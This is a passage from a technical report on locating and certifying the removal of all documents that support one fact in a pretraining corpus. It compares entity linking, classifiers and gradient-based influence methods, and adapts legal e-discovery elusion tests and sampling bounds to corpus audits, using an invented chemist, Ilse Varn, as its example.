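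The searcher must also choose how similar a document must be to count as a match. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) tested similarity cut-offs for the related task of finding training items that duplicate test questions. A conservative estimate put precision at about 5% with a cut-off of 0.80 and 21% with 0.90, both far below the target of 90%. Of 59 sampled items that the lower cut-off removed, 52 were false matches, some only on a related subject. In a search for documents that support a fact, a judge can reject false matches, but this takes time, and raising the cut-off to save time can lower recall.

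### Entity linking and coreference

Aliases, descriptions and pronouns are difficult for all these methods. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, avoid matching names at all by labeling each mention of a person, place or thing with its unique identifier in Wikidata, a public database. A searcher can then ask for every passage that carries a given identifier. They labeled English Wikipedia, which has 3.6 billion tokens, using three sources:

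- **Hyperlinks.** Wikipedia's editors usually link the first mention of an entity to its own article.
- **Entity linking.** A model finds further names and picks the entity whose description best fits the context. This separates Buffalo the city from "Buffalo" as short for the Buffalo Bills, a football team.
- **Coreference resolution.** Another model groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Buffalo Bills", "the Bills", "the team" and "their". The group takes its identifier from the members that the other two sources have already labeled.

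Gottesman and colleagues ran the models on whole articles before cutting the articles into chunks to train their own language models. A chunk that says only "Allen" can therefore be labeled using an earlier chunk that says "Joshua Patrick Allen". They found 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities across 10.5 million chunks. Coreference resolution found 310 million of these mentions, entity linking 203 million and hyperlinks 115 million. These counts overlap because many mentions were found by more than one source. In a manual check of 112 mentions, three were wrong.

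The labeling took five days on eight H100 graphics processors. If processing time grows in proportion to the amount of text, labeling the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix would take one H100 about 180 years. Most web pages also lack Wikipedia's links, though Gottesman and colleagues found that entity linking worked reasonably well by itself.

The retrieval test compared entity search with several string searches on 1,000 entities, chosen to range from obscure to famous. The string searches looked for the entity's main name, with or without its listed aliases, and were either case-sensitive or case-insensitive. Two of them approximated infini-gram and WIMBD. For each entity and method, a language model judged up to 100 randomly chosen chunks from the results. Entity search had more correct chunks in its sample on 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the string search it was compared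 with. Its precision stayed above 97% even in long lists of results, while the precision of one string search fell to 84% and that of a case-insensitive search with aliases fell to 27%.

Gottesman and colleagues report that adding aliases made string search perform 40% worse. Some aliases are ambiguous. For example, "City of Light" is listed as an alias of Buffalo, New York, but it is also a common name for Paris.

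None of these figures measures recall. The wins compare one tool with another, and nobody counted the chunks that both missed. The limit of 100 judged chunks also favors precise methods. If 400 chunks mention an entity, one search might return 100 chunks, of which 97 are correct, and another might return 600, of which 300 are correct. The judge sees 97 correct chunks from the first and about 50 from the second, so the first wins even though its recall is 24% and the second's is 75%. This matters for the result on aliases because a search that includes them returns everything the plain search returns and more, so its recall can't be lower. Someone trying to remove a fact may want to include aliases, even though it means reading more chunks.

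The test also couldn't show how much coreference resolution contributes. Leaving it out had little effect, but the judge was told to accept a chunk only if it contained the entity's name or a standard part of it, and saw only about 130 characters around each mention. A passage that referred to Donald Trump only as "his" was therefore supposed to be rejected even if the label was correct. Three human annotators broadly agreed with the judge, but they saw the same short extracts and had similar instructions. Pronouns in a chunk that also names the entity couldn't affect the count either, because the test counted chunks rather than mentions.

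A search for Varn's birthplace would look for passages labeled with both Varn and Lorvik. This finds "she was born in Lorvik" if the page names Varn elsewhere, but it also finds passages about her summer visit in 1931, so a judge still has to read the results. If a page only calls her "the chemist who discovered ostrine", coreference resolution has no name to attach to the description.

### Trained classifiers

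As in technology-assisted review, a classifier can learn from a judge's decisions and pick out more documents for the judge to check. The new decisions become training examples, and the cycle repeats.

Running a large language model over billions of documents would be expensive, so developers often use the large model to train a smaller one. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes this approach for a system that looks facts up instead of memorizing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro marks the factual statements in a small set of documents, and two small models trained to imitate its markings then process the whole pretraining corpus. A searcher could use the same method for a single fact by having the large model mark only statements about Varn's birthplace.

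Such a classifier can learn paraphrases that nobody thought to search for, but it depends on its examples. If all 900 known documents name Varn, it may learn to require her name and reject the ostrine page. Supporting documents are also so rare that false positives can far outnumber them. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated document in a thousand would flag a million documents in a corpus of a billion. Raising the threshold to avoid this would first discard the lowest-scoring of the flagged documents, which are likely to include the indirect mentions.

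A classifier's misses are hard to imitate in experiments. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses children's stories in English and Spanish, treats the Spanish stories as the material to remove, and simulates imperfect classifiers by leaving a chosen share of them unlabeled. But in a real search for a fact, the missed documents would probably differ from the ones the search found.

### Influence scores

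The methods described so far use only text. *Gradient-based* methods also use the trained model, and estimate how much each document influenced the model's answer without retraining it.

A model's loss on a text is lower when the model gives that text a higher probability. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect it. Gradient-based methods compare the gradient for a training document x with the gradient for the query and its answer, q:

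influence(x, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

The score is high when a change to the model's parameters that makes the document more probable would also make "Lorvik" more probable as the answer. The Hessian matrix H describes how the slope of the loss changes as the parameters change. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out.

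Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a version called TrackStar for a model of this size. They compressed each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers. They also scaled each gradient to a standard length, because long, irrelevant documents otherwise tended to dominate the results. Storing the compressed gradients for 365 million passages took 87 terabytes. At that rate, the 3.87 billion documents of the Olmo 3 mix would need about 920 terabytes.

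Influence scores could in principle find indirect mentions and statistical traces that share no words with the query. But they can miss a document that states a fact plainly if the model had already learned that fact from other documents.

### What word matching and influence each retrieve

Researchers have compared these methods by *fact tracing*, or looking for the training examples behind a model's factual answer. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) set up the first benchmark in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned the mT5 model on Wikipedia sentences and picked out the facts it got right only after this training. They then checked how well each method found the sentences stating those facts.

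The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct sentence comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, averaged over queries. BM25 scored 0.78, although it never used the model. Comparing the model's internal representations scored up to 0.64, a gradient method called TracIn up to 0.62, and the two combined 0.68. BM25 and the combination each placed about 61% of all the correct sentences in the top ten.

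BM25 lost its advantage when the wording varied. In a second test, Akyürek and colleagues invented entities with several spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". Over 99% of TracIn's top ten results were correct, compared with 52% for BM25. To save computation, in both tests they ranked only a limited set of candidates that always included every correct answer, so the gradient methods might have done worse on the full data.

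*TRAK* (2023) introduced another gradient method and applied it to the same benchmark. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test with a small set of candidates, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. It fell to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences in their version of the data.

Chang and colleagues then searched for 5,415 facts in C4, the web corpus they had trained their model on. The table compares TrackStar with BM25 and the embedding model Gecko. The last column shows how much the probability of the right answer rose, on average, after one more training step on a retrieved passage.

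| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was best at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar was best at finding passages that affect the model. Many of TrackStar's top results contained only part of the fact. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, it retrieved a page saying that he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), it retrieved a page about a different man called Alemayehu, perhaps because the model had guessed the city from the name. The definition of support in the Varn example would exclude both pages.

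The third column, which Chang and colleagues call "recall@10", counts a fact as a success if at least one supporting passage reaches the top ten, even if the fact has 1,000 supporting passages. This differs from recall as defined here. In a manual check, their judge had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured recall in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by planting the supporting documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents supported each fact. For a fact with N supporting documents, they counted how many appeared in a method's top N results.

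As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the recall of two gradient methods fell, from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the query brought TRAK's recall close to zero. BM25 performed well throughout, but the invented functions' unique names made word matching easy.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. The usual loss multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned that Varn was born in Lorvik, p for "Lorvik" is close to 1, so the most important word in the document barely affects the document's score. Averaging over the whole document weakens its effect further. They removed the 1 − p factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In a test with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, these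 changes raised one simple method's recall from 1% to 100%. Across six methods and all the settings, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

The new loss was also tested on the 2022 benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. The model's accuracy on the facts fell by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% with TRAK's original ranking. The best result was a fall of 46%, so the model still got many of the facts right after the largest removal tested.

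The best method still varies between benchmarks. Yu and colleagues cite *DATE-LM* (2025), which measures recall in the top 50 results, as an example of BM25 doing worse than gradient methods. They point out that the benchmarks differ in training data, queries and task, which makes the cause hard to identify. *DataDignity* (2026) also plants its evidence. It trains nine models of up to about 8 billion parameters on fabricated encyclopedia articles and compares attribution with eleven retrieval methods. Planting documents lets researchers measure recall, but only for the kinds of document they thought to plant.

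The methods often miss different documents, so a careful searcher would combine their results. Adding another method can't lower recall, although it gives the judge more to read. The overlap between two searches can also help estimate how many documents both missed, as described in a later section.

### No certified recall figure for a single fact

A brief search of research papers found no certified recall figure for a single fact in a web-scale corpus. Gu and colleagues come closest in scale, but they report which questions have support without reporting what share of the supporting pages they found. Yu and colleagues report recall, but for thousands of planted documents rather than billions of natural ones.

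*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a method for certifying recall. It samples both flagged and unflagged items, then combines a lower bound on the number of relevant items found with an upper bound on the number missed to get a lower bound on recall. Gu and colleagues have released their index and their lists of supporting pages, so anyone could start certifying recall for one of their questions by labeling a random sample of the pages their search left out.

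## What a sample of the unflagged documents can prove

To learn how many supporting documents a search missed, you have to check documents it didn't flag. Lawyers do this with an elusion test, in which a reviewer labels a random sample of the unflagged documents. In a lawsuit with a hundred thousand documents, labeling a few hundred can be enough for a useful result.

### The same elusion with high or low recall

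Suppose a search flags 5,000 of a lawsuit's 100,000 documents, and elusion is 1%, meaning that 1% of the 95,000 unflagged documents are relevant. The search has missed 950 relevant documents. If 4,000 of the flagged documents are relevant, recall is 4,000 / 4,950, or 81%. If only 200 are relevant, recall is 200 / 1,150, or 17%, even though elusion is still 1%.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn lawyers against assuming that 3% elusion means 97% recall. In their example of a million documents, 5% elusion corresponds to 55% recall. To calculate recall from elusion, we have to multiply elusion by the size of the unflagged pool and compare the result with the number of relevant documents found.

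### Why labels from the flagged set are not enough

Martin Anthony and Kaveh Salehzadeh Nobari prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that the misses can't be worked out from the flagged set. That would have been easier, since the judge often has to read the flagged set anyway, while labeling the unflagged pool is tedious because almost everything in it is irrelevant.

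Imagine a procedure that uses the judge's labels for the flagged set and the unlabeled text of every document. It returns T, an upper limit on the number of missed documents. The procedure is valid if, whatever the true labels are, T is high enough with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the risk of error we accept, often 5%. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any collection. Imagine a second one with the same documents, the same flagged set and the same labels inside the flagged set, but in which every unflagged document is relevant.
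2. The procedure receives identical information in both cases, so it returns the same T.
3. In the second case, the search has missed all N₀ unflagged documents. A valid procedure must therefore return a T of at least N₀, with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. It must do the same in the first case, even if the search there missed nothing.

In the lawsuit example, the procedure guarantees only that the search missed at most 95,000 documents, which was already known before the judge started reading.

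The reasoning also works with more modest numbers than in the unrealistic second case, where every page on the web gives Ilse Varn's birthplace. The judge would accept the same 900 documents whether the search missed 100 supporting documents or 8,100.

### When the sample contains no relevant documents

Suppose a judge labels n documents drawn at random from the unflagged pool and none of them is relevant. If the true elusion is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^n. We can rule out any q that would make this probability smaller than δ. The largest value left is

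q = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With 300 documents and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.99%, or about 944 of the 95,000 unflagged documents. A statement like this is a *certificate*. The 5% means that if many auditors each drew their own sample, the method would fail for at most 5% of them, giving a limit below the true elusion.

When δ is 5%, the formula gives almost exactly 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 3 is rounded from the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, which is 2.996. The table applies Anthony and Nobari's sample sizes to the two searches above.

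| Elusion to certify | Labels needed if none is relevant | Rule of three | Recall if the search found 4,000 | Recall if it found 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 5% | 59 | 60 | at least 46% | at least 4% |
| at most 2% | 149 | 150 | at least 68% | at least 10% |
| at most 1% | 299 | 300 | at least 81% | at least 17% |
| at most 0.5% | 598 | 600 | at least 89% | at least 30% |

If the sample contains relevant documents, the same method gives a higher limit. For k relevant documents, the limit is the largest q at which the probability of seeing k or fewer is at least δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Statisticians call it exact because its error rate never exceeds δ, even in small samples. A formula based on the hypergeometric distribution gives tighter limits when the auditor draws from a finite pool without picking any document twice.

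### From missed documents to recall

If the judge has labeled the whole flagged set, as in the Varn example, we know how many supporting documents the search found. If the flagged set is too large to read, the auditor can sample it as well. Let U be the upper limit on the number missed and L a lower limit on the number found. Then

recall ≥ L / (L + U).

If U is wrong with probability at most δ₀ and L with probability at most δ₁, both are right with probability at least 1 − δ₀ − δ₁.

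Anthony and Nobari work through an example in which a search flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. They want 95% confidence overall, so they allow a 2.5% risk of error for each limit.

- **Unflagged sentences.** The judge labels 300 of the 70,000 and finds none relevant. The search has therefore missed at most 853.
- **Flagged sentences.** The judge labels 500 of the 30,000 and finds 100 relevant. This suggests that about 6,000 are relevant in total, but the lower limit is 4,983.

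Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85.3%. A simple estimate from the same two samples would be 100%, because the sample of unflagged sentences contained no misses.

The result is sensitive to a single label. If one of the 300 unflagged sentences had been relevant, the limit on misses would have risen to 1,287 and certified recall would have fallen to 79%. With two relevant sentences, the limit would have been 1,668 and certified recall 75%.

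Extra labels raise certified recall far more when they come from the unflagged pool. If the judge used 29,500 more labels to read all the flagged sentences and confirmed that 6,000 were relevant, certified recall would rise only to about 88%. Another 600 labels from the unflagged pool would raise it to almost 95% if they again turned up nothing relevant.

A low certified recall may only mean that the sample was too small to prove high recall. Suppose the search found 6,000 sentences and missed 200, so its recall is 97%. A sample of 300 unflagged sentences then has a 58% chance of containing at least one of the missed sentences, which would lower certified recall to around 79% or less.

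Ahmadia and colleagues give an example of how wide the uncertainty can be. A review of 500,000 documents leaves 491,500 unflagged, and ten of the 1,500 sampled from those are relevant. The review could have missed between 1,720 and 5,900 relevant documents. They take the total number of relevant documents to be 10,000, so recall is between 41% and 83%. Even this range is too narrow, because the 10,000 is an estimate from an earlier sample.

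In the Varn example, certifying 90% recall would require showing that the search missed at most 100 documents out of nearly a billion. Anthony and Nobari also prove that no audit can succeed with far fewer labels than a simple random sample needs, so the size of the pool becomes a serious problem.

### Fixing the search before the audit

These certificates depend on two assumptions. The first is that the searchers fix the search before anyone examines the audit labels.

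Suppose a search leaves 95,000 documents unflagged, 950 of them relevant, and an auditor's sample of 1,000 unflagged documents includes ten of the relevant ones. The searchers study these and add search terms that catch only those ten. If they then reuse the old sample, none of its remaining 990 documents is relevant, and the formula gives an upper limit of 287 missed documents. The search has still missed 940. The formula fails because the searchers chose the new terms to fit this sample.

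The searchers can still use an audit to improve their search, but they need a fresh sample to certify the improved version. Anthony and Nobari point out that even a pass-or-fail result reveals something about where the misses are.

Searchers can also compare several searches if they list them in advance and accept a stricter test for each one. Certifying that elusion is at most 1% for all of ten searches takes 528 labels per search instead of 299. In another of Anthony and Nobari's examples, three increasingly broad searches flag 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection. The judge labels 300 unflagged documents for each search and finds nothing relevant. This certifies that the relevant documents each search misses make up at most 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection, respectively. If the limit is 1%, the searchers can choose the second search and avoid reading the extra documents that the third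 one flags.

The second assumption is that the labels are correct. The certified recall rises if a judge overlooks a relevant document in the unflagged sample, which makes U too low, or accepts an irrelevant document in the flagged sample, which makes L too high. In lawsuits, the main dispute over elusion tests is about this assumption.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

American courts have repeatedly turned to search rules from an antitrust case about chickens raised for meat. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois issued them in January 2018 as the *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*. Maura Grossman served as special master, an expert appointed by the court to help with the case. According to JD Supra's *What Is TAR?*, the order was meant to let the other side see how a party searched without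 micromanaging the search or exposing its lawyers' confidential work.

The order divides the documents into three groups and samples each one separately. Douglas Forrest, a consultant, gives the sample sizes in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from a professional association for e-discovery specialists:

- 500 documents that reviewers read and coded as relevant
- 500 documents that reviewers read and coded as irrelevant
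- 2,000 documents that nobody read, because the software ranked them too low

Grossman and Cormack later adapted the order into a model protocol. It samples 400, 400 and 1,600 documents from the three groups, plus another 1,600 if a keyword search had already removed some documents. If none of the 1,600 unread documents is relevant, they put elusion at no more than 0.23%. The rule of three would give 0.19%. Their figure is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% risk that the true elusion is above the upper limit.

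In the model protocol, a lawyer who knows the case labels all the samples blind. The documents are mixed in random order, and the lawyer can't see which group each came from, how the first reviewer coded it or what score the software gave it. Grossman and Cormack cite experiments in which such information, and even the order of the documents, influenced people's judgments. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) argues that recall estimates are valid only if they rest on independent judgments, and that litigants seldom meet this condition. It proposes mixing blind judgments into the review, so that the parties can compare the review's recall with what they would have achieved by reading everything.

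Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend blind labeling, but add a second pass in which the auditors see the original decisions and may change their own. This could correct mistakes, but it could also pull the auditors toward the decisions they are supposed to check, so the required log of changes is important.

### Elusion-only estimates

Many litigants skip the first two groups and sample only the unread documents. They assume that the reviewers coded everything they read correctly, and estimate recall as

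documents coded relevant / (documents coded relevant + estimated relevant documents among the unread).

The ACEDS article shows what can go wrong, using an invented collection of five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Coded irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
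| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The elusion-only estimate is 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers read and wrongly rejected most of the missing documents, and a sample of the unread documents can't contain those.

A 2024 study by O'Halloran, McManus, Harbison, Grossman and Cormack compared the two approaches on 169,000 documents from a real review. The ACEDS article reports five of the study's results.

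| Recall with all groups sampled | Elusion-only estimate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 94% | 29 |
| 69% | 89% | 20 |
| 24% | 40% | 16 |
| 42% | 67% | 25 |
| 55% | 91% | 36 |

The study calls it "pure fiction" to assume that reviewers were right about every document they marked as relevant. The article presents these five results as examples, so they don't give the average difference.

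Several of the people in this debate also have a stake in it. Grossman and Cormack own trademarks and a patent on review methods. Forrest has advised plaintiffs, who usually want more documents from the other side. He identifies the elusion-only method in the study as that of Relativity, a software company. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* has five authors, three of whom work at Relativity.

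Some of the difference may come from disagreement about what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack say that when two equally competent teams label the same documents, each typically accepts no more than about 70% of the documents the other accepts. If one team read an entire collection, an elusion-only estimate of its recall would be 100%, because nothing would be left unread, but its recall measured against the second team's labels would be at most about 70%. Disagreement between competent teams can therefore produce a difference of 30 points. The study still shows that an elusion-only estimate isn't an estimate of the whole review's recall.

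The law firm Redgrave reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, in a comparison that the ACEDS article quotes. An elusion test estimated one review's recall at 100%, because the sample of unread documents contained nothing relevant. When an expert blindly labeled a random sample of the whole collection, recall was 64%. Redgrave considers both figures accurate, because the first counts as missed only the relevant documents that the software discarded, while the second also counts those that reviewers wrongly rejected.

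### The defense of the cheaper test

The main advantage of an elusion-only test is that it takes less work. In the example with five million documents, it needs 2,000 labels instead of 3,000, and no expert has to recheck the reviewers' decisions. Courts expect effort only in proportion to the stakes, so a small dispute may not justify the extra work.

There is also a technical reason to focus on the unread documents. In *continuous learning*, the software keeps sending reviewers the documents it scores as most likely to be relevant. Ahmadia and colleagues regard the unread documents as the main concern in this kind of review, because the software may have given some relevant ones low scores throughout. They list an elusion test as one way to check for this, and cite *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), in which the court called the test useful.

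In a large case, though, the saving is small. Reviewers in the five-million-document example have already read a million documents, so another 1,000 labels add 0.1% to their work. The extra labels also cover the group that contained most of the missing documents.

For most reviews, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single random sample of the whole collection, which is simpler than sampling each group and also catches reviewers' mistakes. This takes much more labeling when relevant documents are rare. They explain that the sample needs about 385 relevant documents to estimate recall to within five percentage points. If 2% of the collection is relevant, the auditor would have to label about 19,000 documents to find that many.

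Courts have recently favored sampling every group. The ACEDS article reports that in a case about sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the court rejected an elusion-only plan and required the three Broiler Chicken samples. In April 2025, a court in New Jersey did the same in a case about insulin prices. The judge was reluctant to impose the other side's method but found that the defendant hadn't shown its own to be reasonable.

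The same problem occurs when someone removes a fact from a corpus. In the Varn example, the judge rejected 9,100 of the flagged documents. If it was wrong about 4% of them, 364 supporting documents would stay in the corpus, and an elusion test would not detect them. Labeling a blind sample of 500 rejected documents would probably reveal these errors, since about 20 of the 500 would support the fact.

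### Who draws the sample and who may see it

In Grossman and Cormack's model protocol, the party that searched the documents also runs the audit. The other side receives:

- a table that lists every document in the sample, with its group and the expert's label
- copies of relevant documents that the search had identified but the other side hadn't yet received, except those protected by legal privilege
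- the recall estimate and the figures behind it

The other side doesn't receive the documents that the expert labeled irrelevant, so it has to trust those labels. The two sides then discuss whether the search is complete, and go to the court if they can't agree. A recall figure alone isn't enough to decide this. Grossman and Cormack consider recall of 70% to 80% consistent with a good review, but they also ask whether the missed documents contain anything new and important. A missed duplicate matters little in a lawsuit but more in a pretraining corpus, because the model may train on every copy.

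Courts can also set the audit rules for everyone in a case, including parties who join later. The Broiler Chicken order did this, and so did the *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in an antitrust case involving peanut farmers.

An audit of a private training corpus could follow a similar plan, with the AI developer in the place of the party that holds the documents and an outside auditor taking over some of the work:

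1. The developer finishes the search. It then gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of the corpus and of the lists of accepted, rejected and unflagged documents. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The auditor generates the random numbers that select the sample. Because the developer has already committed to the lists, it can't choose convenient documents or move awkward ones to another list.
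3. The developer hands over the selected documents. The auditor checks them against the hash, mixes the groups together and passes them to a judge who doesn't work for the developer.
4. The person who asked for the removal receives the table of labels, the recall calculation and the supporting passages, with other people's private details removed.

The judge could recognize most unflagged pages, because they would have nothing to do with Varn. But an unflagged page that gave her birthplace would look much like a flagged one, so the judge would have little reason to treat it differently.

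A hash can show that the developer hasn't changed the corpus since the audit began, but not that the corpus is complete. Grossman and Cormack's protocol has the same limit, since it assumes the parties have already established that the collection is complete. An auditor would need separate evidence of what the model trained on, including any data the developer added after pretraining. If the developer leaves out a dataset that mentions Varn's birthplace, no sample of the corpus can contain documents from that dataset, however many the judge labels.

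## Sampling when one document in a million is relevant

An audit that works in a lawsuit shows almost nothing about recall at the size of a pretraining corpus. The search for Ilse Varn's birthplace left 999,990,000 documents unflagged. Suppose the judge labels a random 3,000 of them, more than the Broiler Chicken order required, and none supports the fact. The zero-count formula then limits elusion to about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, which means the search could still have missed about 998,000 supporting documents. Since it found 900, the audit shows only that recall is at least 0.09%.

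The judge would very probably get this clean sample no matter how bad the search was. If the search had missed 8,100 supporting documents, leaving it with a recall of 10%, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 97.6% of the time.

### The price of a useful certificate

If m supporting documents lie among N unflagged ones, a random sample of n documents misses all of them with probability at most (1 − n/N)^m. Setting this equal to the accepted risk δ gives the sample size needed to rule out m or more misses:

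n = N(1 − δ^(1/m)).

At 95% confidence, this is roughly 3N/m. To certify 90% recall in the Varn example, the audit must show that the search missed at most 100 documents.

| Recall to certify | Misses allowed | Labels needed if none supports the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89,100 | 34,000 |
| 10% | 8,100 | 370,000 |
| 50% | 900 | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 100 | 29 million |
| 99% | 9 | 259 million |

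At 50 documents an hour, 29 million labels would take one person about 290 years of full-time work. A language model could do the labeling instead, but its mistakes would affect the certificate, as a later section explains.

Even a good search would often fail this audit. A search that missed 50 relevant documents would have 95% recall, but a sample of 29 million documents would contain at least one of those 50 about 77% of the time. Allowing one missed document in the sample would require about 46 million labels.

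The number of labels needed depends on how rare the supporting documents are, not just on the size of the corpus. To certify 90% recall, it is about 27 times the number of documents in the corpus, divided by the number of supporting documents found. If the search had found 900,000 supporting documents instead of 900, the audit would need about 30,000 labels. If it had found the same 900 in the 3.87 billion documents of the Olmo 3 mix, the audit would need about 113 million.

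*DEMUN* (Dvořák, Bím and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this makes in a search for less rare items, pages with music notation in books and newspapers that the Moravian Library in Brno had not cataloged as music. Its first classifier processed about 4 million page images and flagged 100,000. Four people labeled the flagged pages in under two weeks and found 1,507 with music, or about one in every 2,600 pages processed.

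The team wrote that measuring the misses would mean labeling all 4 million images. Instead, they retrained the classifier with different random starting points and found that the new versions missed 1% to 2% of the known music pages. They note that this is a lower bound, because it leaves out any page that every version misses. If they had labeled a random sample of about 69,000 unflagged pages and found no music, they could have certified with 95% confidence that recall was at least 90%. That is less labeling than they had already done. The same certificate for Varn's birthplace requires a sample over 400 times as large.

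### Why a cleverer audit can't be much cheaper

An auditor could choose each document based on the labels so far, instead of drawing the whole sample at once, and stop when they had seen enough. Anthony and Nobari prove that this can't save much labeling, even if the auditor also makes random choices and the labels for the entire flagged set aren't counted.

They require two things of an audit that is meant to rule out m or more misses among N unflagged documents. If the search has missed at least m documents, the audit must pass it with probability no higher than δ. If the search has missed nothing, the audit must pass it with probability at least 1 − β, because an audit that never passes anything is safe but useless. Any audit that meets both conditions must, when there are no misses, label an average of at least

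(1 − β − δ) · N/m

unflagged documents. The proof hides m documents at random and asks whether the audit would notice:

1. Run the audit on a corpus in which the search has missed nothing. It labels T unflagged documents, finds no support in any of them, and passes with probability at least 1 − β.
2. Pick m unflagged documents at random and imagine that they support the fact. Run the audit again with the same random choices.
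3. Unless the audit reaches one of the m documents, it receives the same labels as before. It therefore chooses the same documents, stops at the same point and passes.
4. The chance that the T documents include any of the m is at most mT/N. The audit therefore wrongly passes the second corpus with probability at least 1 − β − mT/N, using the average value of T.
5. This probability can't exceed δ, so the average T must be at least (1 − β − δ)N/m.

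With β and δ both at 5%, any design needs at least 8.9 million labels on average to rule out 101 misses in the Varn example. The simple random sample needs 29 million, so a better design could save at most about 70% of the labels.

The bound holds because the audit has to be valid whichever documents support the fact. Step 2 is as likely to hide a supporting document among football scores as among pages about Lorvik. Anyone would expect the pages about Lorvik to be more likely to give Varn's birthplace, and an audit that assumed this could take far less work, but its certificate would then depend on the assumption being right.

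### Sampling by search score

Most search methods give each document a score, and auditors can use the scores to decide where to look. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the documents into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. If group s has N_s documents and r_s of the n_s labeled ones support the fact, the estimated number of misses is

Σ N_s · r_s / n_s.

Each hit counts for the N_s / n_s documents that its label represents. If π_s is the true share of supporting documents in group s, the variance of the estimate is approximately

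Σ N_s² · π_s(1 − π_s) / n_s.

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when n_s is proportional to N_s √(π_s(1 − π_s)). Larger groups need more labels, and so do groups split more evenly between supporting and irrelevant documents.

Oard and Webber give the example of a collection of 500,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant. A search retrieves 5,000 documents, half of them relevant. The auditor has 2,400 labels to estimate how many documents in the whole collection are relevant.

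| Sampling plan | Middle 95% of estimates | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 3,172 to 7,190 | 4,018 |
| Two groups, 1% of labels to retrieved documents | 3,352 to 6,730 | 3,378 |
| Two groups, 10% to retrieved documents | 3,583 to 6,622 | 3,039 |
| Two groups, 50% to retrieved documents | 3,275 to 7,144 | 3,869 |

The plan that uses 10% of its labels on the retrieved documents would need only about 1,360 labels to match the simple random sample. The best share under the formula is about 7%.

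Good classifier scores can also make recall estimates more precise. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, tests a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. The paper divides the paragraphs into ten groups by score and samples 60 from each. This reduces the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014, where the true recall is 0.95. The data suit the method because most of the paragraphs about wages score above 0.9 and very few score below 0.6.

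Bad classifier scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a person still decides every label, and the classifier only sorts the documents into groups. An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many possible samples, but the estimate from a single sample can still be far off.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public tests of search systems, used stratified sampling on a collection of 569,034 Enron emails. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes how the organizers grouped the messages by which teams had selected them. For a request about energy schedules and bids, the teams left 489,347 messages unselected. The organizers sampled 1,100 of these, so each relevant message in the sample added about 445 to the estimated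 number of relevant messages.

In a pretraining corpus, the weights are much larger. Suppose an auditor divides the unflagged documents in the Varn example into three groups by score and labels 10,000 from each.

| Group | Documents | Labels | Documents each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 990,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| Middle scores | 99,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Lowest scores | 900,000,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

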